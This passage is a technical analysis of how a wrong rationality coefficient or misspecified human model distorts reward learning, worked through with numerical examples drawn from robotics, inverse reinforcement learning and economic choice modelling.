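The proposition does hold if all the candidate reward functions assign the same numbers to the options in different orders, as in the example with A and B. The sum is then the same for every candidate, and no candidate can give the chosen option a higher reward than the true reward function does. A weaker statement holds in general. If the person chooses the best of $n$ options, that choice has a probability of at least $1/n$ under the true reward function, whatever coefficient the learner assumes, so it is at least as likely as it would be if the person chose at random.

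#### Proposition 2: confidence and the coefficient

The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as its assumed coefficient increases. Ghosal and colleagues argue from the two extremes. At 0, the posterior equals the prior. As the coefficient goes to infinity, the learner rules out every reward function under which the chosen option is not the best. Comparing the extremes doesn't show that confidence rises throughout the range between them, and sometimes it doesn't rise throughout.

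For example, a learner might be sure that A is better than B but think the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2. If the person then chooses A, a learner using a coefficient of 1 raises the probability of the larger gap to 62%. With a coefficient of 10, the probability rises only to 53%, and with 100 it stays at about 50%, because a person that reliable would choose A in either case. The learner is therefore most confident about the size of the gap at a moderate coefficient.

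The proof also covers only a single choice. With several choices, there may be no reward function under which all of them were best. As the coefficient grows, the likelihood of a reward function then falls roughly as $\exp(-\hat\beta \times \text{shortfall})$, where the shortfall is the total reward the person seems to have given up by their choices. A learner with a very high coefficient therefore settles on the reward function with the smallest shortfall. This danger is more specific than overconfidence, because the learner may conclude that the person hardly cares about the outcome.

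#### Proposition 3: a mistaken choice

The third proposition concerns a person who makes a mistake. If they choose $c_h$ when the best option was $c^*$, the likelihood of the true reward function $r^*$ satisfies

$$P(c_h \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le \exp\left(-\hat\beta\,\left(r^*(c^*) - r^*(c_h)\right)\right).$$

The bound is correct, and it shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient increases, but the likelihood itself can rise at first. For example, if one option is worth 1, another is worth 0.9 and eight are worth 0, and the person picks the second best, that choice has a probability of 10% under the true reward function at a coefficient of 0. The probability rises to 37% at a coefficient of 5, because a fairly reliable person avoids the eight worthless options, and then falls to 0.7% at 50.

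Also, a low likelihood does harm only if another reward function explains the mistake better. Suppose A is better than B by 1, the only rival reward function makes A better by 2, and the person chooses B. With a coefficient of 5, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of only 0.7%, but the rival gives it 0.005%. If the two started out equally probable, the true one now has a posterior probability of over 99%. Overconfidence did so much harm in the earlier example because the mistaken choice was correct under the only rival.

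Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate the coefficient well to err on the low side. The propositions give a good reason to avoid a high coefficient, because a few mistakes can then leave the learner with almost no confidence in the truth. But they don't show that a low one is safer in general, and it isn't in the bet where a mistake costs 2. Recent experiments by Bajgar and colleagues lend the advice some support when data are scarce, because their learner then predicted an expert's best actions most accurately if it assumed the expert was less reliable than they were.

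### Estimating how badly a policy could do

Sometimes the learner's confidence is itself the product. Before a hospital robot lifts a patient out of bed, its operators would want to know how much worse its learned policy might be than the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to calculate this from demonstrations:

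1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate the policy loss the robot would incur if that reward function were the true one.
3. Sort the losses and report a high one, such as the 95th percentile, with a small allowance for the limited number of draws.

The result is an upper bound on the loss. If the posterior is too narrow, the draws may include few reward functions under which the policy does badly, and the bound will be too low. Rescaling the rewards can't compensate for a wrong rationality coefficient here, because Brown and Niekum fix the total size of the reward weights at 1. They need some such constraint because doubling the rewards would otherwise double the loss without changing which policy is best.

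They tested the coefficient, $c$, in 200 random 9-by-9 grids where the learner had to infer the cost of different terrains. The simulated demonstrator took the best action 80% of the time and a random action 20% of the time. Higher coefficients gave tighter bounds. For values above 1 and up to 10, the bounds still rarely fell below the true loss, and they were tighter than a worst-case bound that ignores which reward functions are likely. At 50, the bounds often understated the true loss because the learner had fitted the demonstrator's random actions as if they were deliberate.

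A value of 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that, according to Brown and Niekum, earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations. Brown and Niekum themselves used 100 when the demonstrations were perfect. At 50, an action that is worse than the best one by just 0.1 should be less than 1% as likely, which is hard to reconcile with someone who acts at random a fifth of the time.

However, no coefficient is exactly right for this demonstrator, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these random actions don't depend on how much reward they lose. The experiment therefore shows that a coefficient can be much too high for noisy behaviour, but it doesn't measure the effect of a known gap between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta^*$. It also shows that a wide range of coefficients can be tolerable, since the bounds were accurate over most of a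 tenfold range.

An overly optimistic bound does damage when someone acts on it. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns the method into a rule for when a robot should stop asking for demonstrations. The robot stops when it is 95% confident that its loss is below a threshold, which the user sets as a share of the loss a random policy would incur. An overconfident robot stops too soon and acts on a bad policy, while underconfidence wastes the user's time by making the robot ask for more demonstrations than it needs.

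Trinh and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The robot's judgments about whether it had seen enough stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False judgments that it had seen enough rose faster, but stayed below 5% until the share reached about 20%. Adding suboptimal demonstrations had no clear effect on how many demonstrations the robot asked for.

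In a study with 11 people, 14% of the demonstrations in a grid task and 8% in a driving task were suboptimal, both within the range the robot could handle. But the safe range presumably depends on the assumed coefficient, since a fixed value overestimates people's rationality more as they make more mistakes. Trinh and colleagues did not tune the coefficient to the demonstrator. For future work, they suggest doing so with a calibration stage like the one Ghosal and colleagues used.

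### Predicting where people will walk

A robot that moves among people also needs to know how sure it is about where they will go next. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small quadcopter that crosses a room while someone walks through it. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the quadcopter can't rely on dodging at the last moment.

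The robot is given a reward function for the person, who wants to reach a goal by the shortest path. It predicts their steps using the Boltzmann formula, with Q-values in metres walked. Because the reward function is fixed, the robot can't adjust it to offset a wrong coefficient, so the error directly affects the predictions. With a coefficient of 10, a step that adds 0.3 metres to the journey is 5% as likely as a direct one. With a coefficient of 0.05, the two steps are almost equally likely, so the predicted positions spread out across the room.

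Fisac and colleagues compared robots that use these two fixed values with one that infers the coefficient. That robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each step the person takes. It also gives older evidence less weight, because a person's predictability can change from moment to moment. A person who steps around something the robot can't see looks irrational to it, so its estimate of the coefficient falls and it predicts a wider range of movements. The researchers therefore call the coefficient "model confidence" and treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model fits, rather than of the person's rationality.

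They recorded 16 people walking in three situations, 48 walks in all, and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter that rejected any plan with a predicted collision probability above 1%:

| Situation | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a goal the robot knows | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three |
| Person avoids a coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | The robot that infers the coefficient keeps further away than both others | Shortest for the robot that infers the coefficient |
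| Person visits two known goals and then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter for the robot that infers the coefficient |

The fixed coefficients differ by a factor of 200, but in the first situation this had little effect on either measure. The low value didn't slow the robot down there, although Fisac and colleagues had expected it to. An error in the coefficient mattered only when the person did something that the robot's model couldn't explain.

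The coffee-spill result complicates the advice to err low, because the robot with the low coefficient also came closer to people than the one that adapted. One possible reason is that a prediction spread over the whole room puts little probability on any one spot. The room was 3.66 metres square, and the robot had to keep the person out of a 0.3-metre square around itself. A prediction spread evenly over the floor would put about 0.7% of the probability in that square, which is below the 1% limit before the planner adds its margin for steering errors. The planner could then accept a close pass as safe when the robot is very uncertain. If so, whether low confidence makes a robot cautious depends on how it turns predictions into actions.

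Later systems still infer the rationality coefficient. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a robot that switches between a high and a low value as it observes a person's actions. The designer sets the low value according to how wide a range of behaviour the robot should guard against, so the robot can still be too bold if that value is too high.

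*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers the coefficient and the person's goal together. This is useful because someone who veers away from one goal may be walking erratically or heading steadily for another. The method simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. Lu and colleagues tried it on a real robot that shared a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people.

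Both kinds of error appeared in their trials. Around several people, the robot was too cautious because the predicted positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues narrowed the predictions without changing the coefficient, by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still. The robot also had some near misses, which they attributed to inaccurate tracking and mismatches between the model and people's real behaviour. For instance, people often adjusted their path in response to the robot, which no value of the coefficient can represent. Lu and colleagues did not run the same trials with a fixed coefficient, so the 2018 comparison remains the more direct evidence of the harm a wrong one does.

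## When does the error reverse a ranking?

If a wrong rationality coefficient only makes the learner too confident or too hesitant, the learner recovers as data accumulate. But a wrong coefficient can also change which reward function fits the data best, and more data then make the learner more confident in the wrong one. The examples below assume unlimited data, so the learner has the exact frequency of each choice the person makes.

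### Rewards of fixed size

Suppose every option has two features, and an option with amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ is worth $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The true weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The learner estimates them under the assumption that the weight vector has length 1, meaning that $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. The true weights satisfy this, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The assumption also looks harmless, because the scale of a reward function doesn't affect which policy is best. Ghosal and colleagues make the same assumption in their simulations, where a reward function gives a weight to each of four tile colours.

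The person has a coefficient of 0.5 and repeatedly makes two choices, one between a unit of the first feature and nothing, and the other between a unit of the second feature and nothing. They choose the first feature over nothing 60% of the time and the second over nothing 57% of the time.

A learner that assumes a coefficient of 5 could explain these shares perfectly with weights of 0.08 and 0.06, but those weights are too short. At the true weights it expects shares of 98% and 95%, which are far too high. It therefore settles on the weights of length 1 that maximise the average log-likelihood,

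$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \Big[ p_i \ln \sigma(\hat\beta w_i) + (1-p_i) \ln\big(1-\sigma(\hat\beta w_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the time the person takes feature $i$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. The table gives the result for several assumed coefficients. It also compares one unit of the second feature, which is really worth 0.6, with half a unit of the first, which is really worth 0.4.

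| Assumed coefficient | Best-fitting weights | Learned value of one unit of feature 2 | Learned value of half a unit of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.81 and 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.92 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.996 and 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Doubling the coefficient has little effect, but by four times the true value, the ranking of the two options has reversed. At ten times, the learner gives the second feature almost no weight.

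As before, a learner with a very high coefficient favours the reward function under which the person seems to have given up the least. The person turns down the first feature 40% of the time and the second 43% of the time, so the average shortfall is about $0.40\,w_1 + 0.43\,w_2$. This is 0.58 at the true weights but only 0.40 at weights of 1 and 0. Shrinking both weights would reduce the shortfall, but the fixed length allows the learner to shrink only one, so it shrinks the weight of the feature that the person turns down more often.

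A learner with a very low coefficient avoids this problem. It predicts shares close to 50% whatever the weights are, so the penalty for mistakes depends almost entirely on the length of the weights, which is fixed. The best fit therefore has weights proportional to the amounts by which the actual shares exceed 50%. These amounts are 9.9 and 7.4 percentage points, and their ratio is almost exactly that of 0.8 to 0.6.

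So when rewards have a fixed size, overestimating the coefficient can do far more damage than underestimating it by the same factor. This may partly explain the asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues found. The example doesn't show how much of that result it explains, because their learner gets only five pieces of feedback at a time and averages over its posterior.

Underestimating rationality isn't entirely safe either. If the person's coefficient is 5, they take the two features 98% and 95% of the time. Because these shares exceed 50% by nearly equal amounts, a learner that assumes a coefficient of 0.05 infers similar weights, 0.73 and 0.68. It then ranks one unit of the second feature above 0.9 units of the first, although their true values are 0.6 and 0.72.

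Asking about the two options directly may not correct the ranking when the learner overestimates the coefficient. The person with a coefficient of 0.5 chooses the better option, one unit of the second feature, over half a unit of the first in 52.5% of comparisons. If the learner asks this question as often as the other two and still assumes a coefficient of 5, the best-fitting weights are 0.92 and 0.39, so it still ranks half a unit of the first feature higher.

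Comparing the learner's predictions with the data would show that something is wrong. With weights of 0.996 and 0.09, the learner predicts that the person will take the first feature 99% of the time, but they take it 60% of the time. If the learner could adjust its coefficient, it would find the true value of 0.5, because the fixed length of the weights sets their scale.

### A cost the learner already knows

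Fixing a single term in the reward function has different consequences from fixing its overall size. Suppose a detour costs 1, which the learner knows, and brings a gain of 2, which it doesn't. The person has a coefficient of 0.5 and takes the detour 62% of the time. Writing $c$ for the cost and $g$ for the gain, the learner matches this share if

$$\hat\beta\,(\hat g - c) = \beta^*(g - c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat g = c + \frac{\beta^*}{\hat\beta}\,(g - c).$$

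The error rescales the difference between gain and cost. Because the cost is fixed at 1, only the gain changes. If the cost could scale with the gain, the error would cancel out.

A learner that assumes a coefficient of 2 infers a gain of 1.25, so it rejects the same detour when the penalty is 1.5 and misses out on a net gain of 0.5. A learner that assumes 0.1 infers a gain of 6, so it accepts the detour even when the penalty is 5 and takes a net loss of 3.

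Here underestimation is the more dangerous mistake. However far the learner overestimates the coefficient, its estimate of the gain stays between 1 and 2, so it never loses more than 1 by refusing. If it underestimates the coefficient, its estimate has no upper limit, and a learner that assumes a coefficient of 0.01 would give up 50 for something worth 2.

If the gain is instead 0.5, the detour isn't worth its original cost, and the person takes it 44% of the time. A coefficient of 2 gives an estimated gain of 0.875, so the learner will accept a cost of 0.8 and lose 0.3. A coefficient of 0.1 gives −1.5, so the learner infers that the detour is unpleasant and rejects it even at no cost, forgoing a gain of 0.5. In general, overestimating rationality pulls the estimated gain towards the known cost, and underestimating it pushes the estimate away. Which error does more harm depends on the true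 gain and on what the learner is offered next.

The same trouble arises if the fixed term appears only when the learner acts. One such term is the KL penalty in language model training, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

A known cost can also help if it varies. Suppose the original detour, with its gain of 2, sometimes has a cost of 1.5, and the person then takes it 56% of the time. The log odds fall from 0.5 to 0.25 as the cost rises by 0.5, which is only possible with a coefficient of 0.5. A learner with its coefficient fixed at 2 cannot fit both shares. It infers a gain of 1.45 and expects shares of 71% and 47%, so it wrongly predicts that the person will usually refuse the detour at the higher cost.

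### One coefficient for sources that differ

A learner with no restrictions on the reward function can still get a ranking wrong if its data come from sources of different reliability. Suppose two features have true weights of 1 and 3. The learner learns about the first from a task the person does well, with a coefficient of 2, and about the second from a task they do badly, with a coefficient of 0.2. They might answer simple questions about the first and demonstrate the second with an awkward joystick. The person chooses the first feature over nothing 88% of the time and the second over nothing 65% of the time.

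A learner that assumes a coefficient of 1 for both features infers weights of $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. The less important feature looks more than three times as important as the other. Using another value of $\hat\beta$ doesn't correct the order, because it divides both estimates by the same number. The order comes out wrong whenever the person is more reliable about the less important feature and the ratio between the coefficients, here 10, exceeds the ratio between the weights, here 3.

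The learner needs only the ratio between the coefficients to repair the ranking. If it assumes coefficients of 10 and 1, both are five times too high, but the weights it infers, 0.2 and 0.6, are in the right order and proportion. The guarantee that a wrong coefficient does no harm therefore holds in a weaker form: the learner can misjudge how reliable the person is overall, as long as it knows how much more reliable they are in one task than in the other.

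The learner can't detect this error from the data, because weights of 2 and 0.6 with a coefficient of 1 predict exactly the observed shares of 88% and 65%.

Asking the person to compare the features directly doesn't always correct the ranking. If they answer this question with the lower coefficient of 0.2, they choose the second feature 60% of the time. A learner that asks all three questions equally often and assumes a coefficient of 1 then infers weights of 1.20 and 1.14, which are still in the wrong order. It would need a larger share of direct comparisons to get the order right.

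The error can reverse a ranking when the person's reliability varies from state to state. Suppose a robot learns from a person who makes one choice in each of two rooms. In the first room, the right action is better than the wrong one by 1, and the person's coefficient is 2. In the second, it is better by 3, and their coefficient is 0.2. If the robot assumes a coefficient of 1 in both rooms, it infers gaps of 2 and 0.6. It still picks the right action in both rooms, as Skalse and Abate's theorem on optimal policies implies, but it misranks the policies that get only one room right. If it has time to do only one room properly, it will choose the first and lose 3 in the second, when it could have chosen the second and lost only 1.

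Differences in reliability do less damage when they are unrelated to what the learner asks. Suppose half the answers about each feature have a coefficient of 2 and half have 0.2, perhaps because careful and careless people answer the same questions. The learner sees shares of 72% and 82% and infers weights of 0.92 and 1.53. The features are still in the right order, but the ratio of their weights has fallen from 3 to 1.7, so the learner would wrongly prefer two units of the first feature to one of the second.

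### Scale and taste in economics

Economists who study how people choose products or travel routes faced this problem long before reward learning existed. They use the same logistic formula but call the weights "tastes" and the coefficient "scale". Hess and Rose note in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that economists can infer only the product of the two from people's choices.

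If two groups produce different estimates, they may want different things, or one group may choose more erratically. In 1993, Swait and Louviere published a test meant to distinguish these cases. It checks whether multiplying one group's weights by a single factor makes them match the other's. For example, weights of 1 and 2 in one group and 0.5 and 1 in the other are consistent with identical tastes and different amounts of noise. But no positive factor turns weights of 1 and 2 into 2 and 1, so a difference in noise alone can't account for that pair.

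The test requires the groups to have weighed several of the same features. In the example with weights of 1 and 3, each source covers a different feature, so there are no shared weights to compare. *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (Bradley and Daly, 1992) describes a related method for estimating the relative scale of different data sources. It requires at least two weights in common, because with only one, a difference in noise would look the same as a difference in how much that feature matters.

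Bradley and Daly applied the method to interviews with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. In each of three experiments, people ranked nine cards describing different bus services. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as eight choices, first the best of nine cards, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. They suspected that people take more care over the cards they like best, so they estimated a separate scale for each choice.

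They were right. Relative to its value for the first choice, the scale was between 0.39 and 0.79 for the second to fourth choices, and between 0.13 and 0.43 for the last three. To check that the method hadn't produced the decline, they simulated rankings with the same noise at every choice, and the decline disappeared.

Allowing for these differences changed what the commuters seemed to want. The table shows the weights of four features as multiples of the weight of a 20% fare rise in the same experiment. A number above 1 means the feature matters more than the fare rise.

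| Feature | One scale for all choices | Separate scale for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Having to change buses once | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| Buses clean inside and out | 0.66 | 1.36 |
| A shelter at the bus stop | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| A journey 20% shorter | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Under the simpler model, commuters would not accept a 20% fare rise in return for clean buses, but under the other they would. The estimates are too imprecise to be certain that any of the three ratios above 1 really is above 1, but the first two changed by a factor of about two. Letting all the weights differ from one choice to the next improved the fit further than separate scales alone, so people's apparent tastes, as well as their reliability, differed between the top and the bottom of the ranking.

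Bradley and Daly got a different result in a second study, for the Dutch railways, in which 234 travellers each made about 13 choices between pairs of train services. Their answers became noisier as the interview went on, and by the twelfth question the scale was about a third of its value at the second. Yet correcting for this hardly changed the estimated value of travel time, which was 11.6 guilders an hour with or without the correction. One likely reason is that the pairs came in random order, so tiredness affected the answers about time and about money equally. In the Stockholm rankings, by contrast, the quality of the services on the cards determined which choices came late.

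### When scale differs from person to person

A researcher can record rank and question order, but it is much harder to allow for differences between people when nothing identifies the reliable ones. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) report that some researchers think much of the apparent variety in tastes is really variety in scale, meaning that people mostly agree about the relative importance of features but some choose more randomly. Fiebig and colleagues built a model that allows for both kinds of difference and compared it with simpler ones on ten data sets.

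Hess and Rose object that models that let the scale vary between people can't separate reliability from strength of preference, since someone whose weights are all twice as large as average may be twice as reliable or may care twice as much. They use a Danish survey in which 2,197 people chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost. With one scale for everyone, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 38 kroner. It fell to less than 9 kroner when they let the scale vary between people but kept the relative importance of time and cost the same for all. A toll road that saves an hour for 20 kroner would therefore be worth the toll under the first model but not under the second.

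The second model's much better fit doesn't show that its estimate is right, because the model had no other way to represent differences between people. It attributed all of them to scale, including any real disagreement about the value of time. Hess and Rose then let the weights for time and cost vary freely between people, so one person could have large weights for both. Adding a separate scale for each person barely improved the fit, since the weights could already account for anything the scale could. *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2017) likewise shows that a standard model with freely correlated weights already allows for differences in scale.

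Whether someone cares twice as much or is merely twice as consistent may not matter if the aim is to predict what they will choose. It matters a great deal to a learner that has to combine people's interests, because the person who cares more arguably has a stronger claim.

Hess and Rose recommend tying the scale to something measurable, such as a characteristic of the person or the question, or using other evidence of how carefully people answered. Researchers don't always look for differences in scale. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 28 choice experiments, found that 20 examined differences in preferences but only one analysed differences in scale.

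### Teachers who know some things better than others

The closest counterpart in reward learning is *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), which replaces the single coefficient with a function of the teacher and the question. Four simulated teachers with different specialities compare pairs of short clips of a simulated body in motion. A teacher's coefficient is highest, at 1, for clips in their own speciality and falls for unfamiliar ones, but the learner treats every answer as equally reliable.

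Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained the learner on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They either picked a teacher at random for each question or picked the one with the highest coefficient. The figures are average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations.

| How the teacher was chosen | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
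| Highest coefficient for the question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is large and clear, but the results for the pole vary so much between runs that five runs are inconclusive. It is also hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the wrong coefficient, because picking the best teacher makes the answers more accurate as well as more uniform in reliability, and greater accuracy would help any learner. Separating the two effects would require keeping the random teachers and giving the learner the correct coefficient for each answer, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman did not do. Their method of choosing teachers also relies on knowing the coefficients, which they note wouldn't be feasible with real people.

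Some questions had no good teacher, because every teacher's coefficient is low when the two clips belong to different specialities. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such questions by choosing pairs of similar clips. When they always used the best teacher, this raised the average reward for walking slightly, from 890 to 950, but lowered it for the pole from 756 to 580. They suggest that questions about similar clips may be uninformative. When they looked for similar pairs that the learner was also unsure about, the averages were 939 for walking and 794 for the pole.

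Avoiding these questions also removes the only direct evidence of how much one speciality matters relative to another, since comparisons within a speciality show only which clips are better there. In the example with weights of 1 and 3, the direct comparison was the only question that gave evidence for the right order, and the person answered it badly.

A learner could instead try to infer how reliability varies. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes replacing the constant coefficient with a function of the state, though it offers only limited preliminary results. In the two-room example, such a function can describe the person correctly, with gaps of 1 and 3 and coefficients of 2 and 0.2. But gaps of 2 and 0.6 with a coefficient of 1 in both rooms predict the same choices. If the coefficient can take any value in each state, the person's choices show which action is better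 in each room but not which room matters more. To learn that, the learner needs other information, such as a reward it knows to be the same in both rooms or a separate test of how reliable the person is in each.

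## How much can a small error in the human model cost?

Besides using a wrong coefficient, a learner can fail to account for people overvaluing the near future, misjudging how objects move and overestimating their control over chance events. No learner will model all of this perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argued in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it usually does. Skalse and Abate argued in 2024 that this isn't guaranteed, however small the error in the model.

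### Measuring the error in the model

Hong and colleagues compare the person's choice probabilities, $\pi^*$, with the ones the learner's model predicts, $\tilde\pi$. They use the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions is 0 if the predictions are exactly right, and very large if the person often does things to which the model gives almost no probability. If a person chooses A 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%, the divergence is 0.083 nats.

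In a sequential problem, the divergence differs from state to state. The worst-case divergence is the largest value across all states and all reward functions the learner considers. The weighted divergence is the average across states under the true reward function, with each state weighted by how often the person visits it. If a model is wrong only in states the person never visits, its weighted divergence is 0, but its worst-case divergence may be large.

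Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by a list of parameters, $\theta$, which the learner estimates by maximum likelihood. The reward error is the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the estimate $\tilde\theta$. They measure this error rather than policy loss because people may use the learned reward in a new environment, and some environments greatly amplify small differences between reward functions.

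### How a tiny difference can ruin the estimate

In Theorem 2, Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever, a person could stay within a set limit on the worst-case divergence and still make the reward error more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. Such a person could exist for any data set, any model the learner might use and any limit. Each observed action is also the one this person is most likely to take, so the data don't look like a fluke.

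The proof constructs such a person:

1. Find the parameters the learner would infer from the data.
2. Choose true parameters far away from them.
3. Under these true parameters only, raise the person's probability density to a sharp spike around each observed action.
4. Narrow the spikes until the divergence is below the limit.

The learner's model of the human leaves out the spikes, so it fits the actions with the wrong parameters. A learner whose model included the spikes would recover the true parameters from the same actions.

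In Hong and colleagues' example, actions and the parameter both range from 0 to 1, and people with higher parameters generally prefer higher actions. But for someone with a parameter near 0, the probability density spikes to a billion times its usual level around one high action. A learner that sees this action infers a parameter near 1.

If the spike is at 0.99 and is $10^{-12}$ wide, the divergence is only about 0.012, but the person then acts within the spike only about once in 1,700 choices. When actions are continuous, even the most likely action can be very rare. Hong and colleagues consider the construction too contrived to matter in practice. A wrong coefficient could never produce it, because changing the coefficient affects actions according to their value, so an action and its close neighbours become more or less likely together.

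The error stated in the theorem is also slightly too large. If the parameter lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the maximum. The construction works with a quarter in place of a half.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' Theorem 3 is more encouraging, but it assumes that a single setting of the parameters fits the data best and that the action probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number $c$. The curve then has at most one peak, so once raising the parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

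Hong and colleagues give an example that violates this. In a 3-by-3 grid, going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as the parameter increases.

If both assumptions hold, the expected reward error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{weighted divergence}.$$

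Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so better models of people lead to better guarantees.

The published proof wrongly drops a term by treating it as a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The term isn't a KL divergence because it averages over the person's actual choices, not the choices they would make under the learned reward. For example, it is −0.026 when the person's coefficient is 1, the learner assumes 2 and the true gap is 1.

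With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. No model can fit the person's choices better than their own choice probabilities do. Under the learner's model, the true parameters therefore fit worse than the learner's estimate by at most the divergence. By strong log-concavity, they also fit worse by at least $c/2$ times their squared distance from the estimate. The squared distance is therefore at most $2/c$ times the divergence. This argument requires only the learner's model to be strongly log-concave.

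Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two biases. If a person has a discount rate of $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the weighted divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. They prove a similar limit for people with wrong beliefs about where their actions lead. Both limits shrink to 0 with the bias, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. A model that simply predicted all five actions equally often would never have a divergence above 1.6.

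If the coefficient is wrong and the Q-values in each state differ by at most $\Delta$, the divergence has a tighter limit of $\Delta^2(\hat\beta-\beta^*)^2/8$. The limit holds because taking the log of the Boltzmann formula's denominator and differentiating twice with respect to the coefficient gives the variance of the Q-values, which can't exceed $\Delta^2/4$. For a Q-value gap of 1 and coefficients of 1 and 2, the limit is 0.125 and the actual divergence is 0.083.

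### What the bound counts as an error

Take the two options again, with a true gap of 1 and a person whose coefficient is 1. The only parameter is the gap.

| Assumed coefficient | Divergence | Learned gap | Squared reward error | Option ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 2 | 1 | A (correct) |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0 | A (correct) |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A (correct) |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.64 | A (correct) |

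Suppose the learner assumes a coefficient of 2 and considers gaps between −1 and 1. The largest $c$ that works for both the person and the model is then about 0.197, so Hong and colleagues' Theorem 3 limits the squared error to 0.84. The actual squared error is 0.25, which is within this bound. But this error is a harmless rescaling, because the learner still ranks the options correctly.

The bound also holds only if the size of rewards is limited, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows and no positive $c$ works for every gap. The cancellation theorem, by contrast, applies only if the learner considers every rescaling of the true reward.

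A more harmful mistake can be smaller by both of Hong and colleagues' measures. If A's true reward is 0.1 higher than B's, a person with a coefficient of 1 should choose A 52.5% of the time. A slight bias towards B could lower this to 47.5%. The learner would then wrongly prefer B, even though the divergence is only 0.005 and the squared reward error is 0.04.

The divergence is a better guide if the learner will also act noisily. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner whose objective includes a fixed bonus for randomness. A wrong coefficient then adds a loss that more demonstrations don't remove, and the upper bound on this loss grows with the square of $\beta^*/\hat\beta - 1$. In the table's example with an assumed coefficient of 2, such a learner chooses A 73% of the time when it should choose it 88% of the time. Its loss, including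 the bonus, is exactly the divergence divided by the assumed coefficient, which is about 0.041.

### Why no small error is safe in the worst case

Skalse and Abate measure reward error by STARC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. They assume unlimited data, so none of the error comes from an unlucky sample.

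Their Theorem 2 covers people whose policy is always within some small distance $\delta$ of the one the learner's model predicts. The learner's error is guaranteed to stay below a chosen threshold only if the model predicts policies more than $\delta$ apart for any two reward functions that are further apart than the threshold. Suppose instead that the model predicts policies within $\delta$ of each other for two very different reward functions. A person with one of these reward functions could then behave exactly as the model predicts for the other. Their behaviour would barely depart from the model, but the learner would get their values badly wrong.

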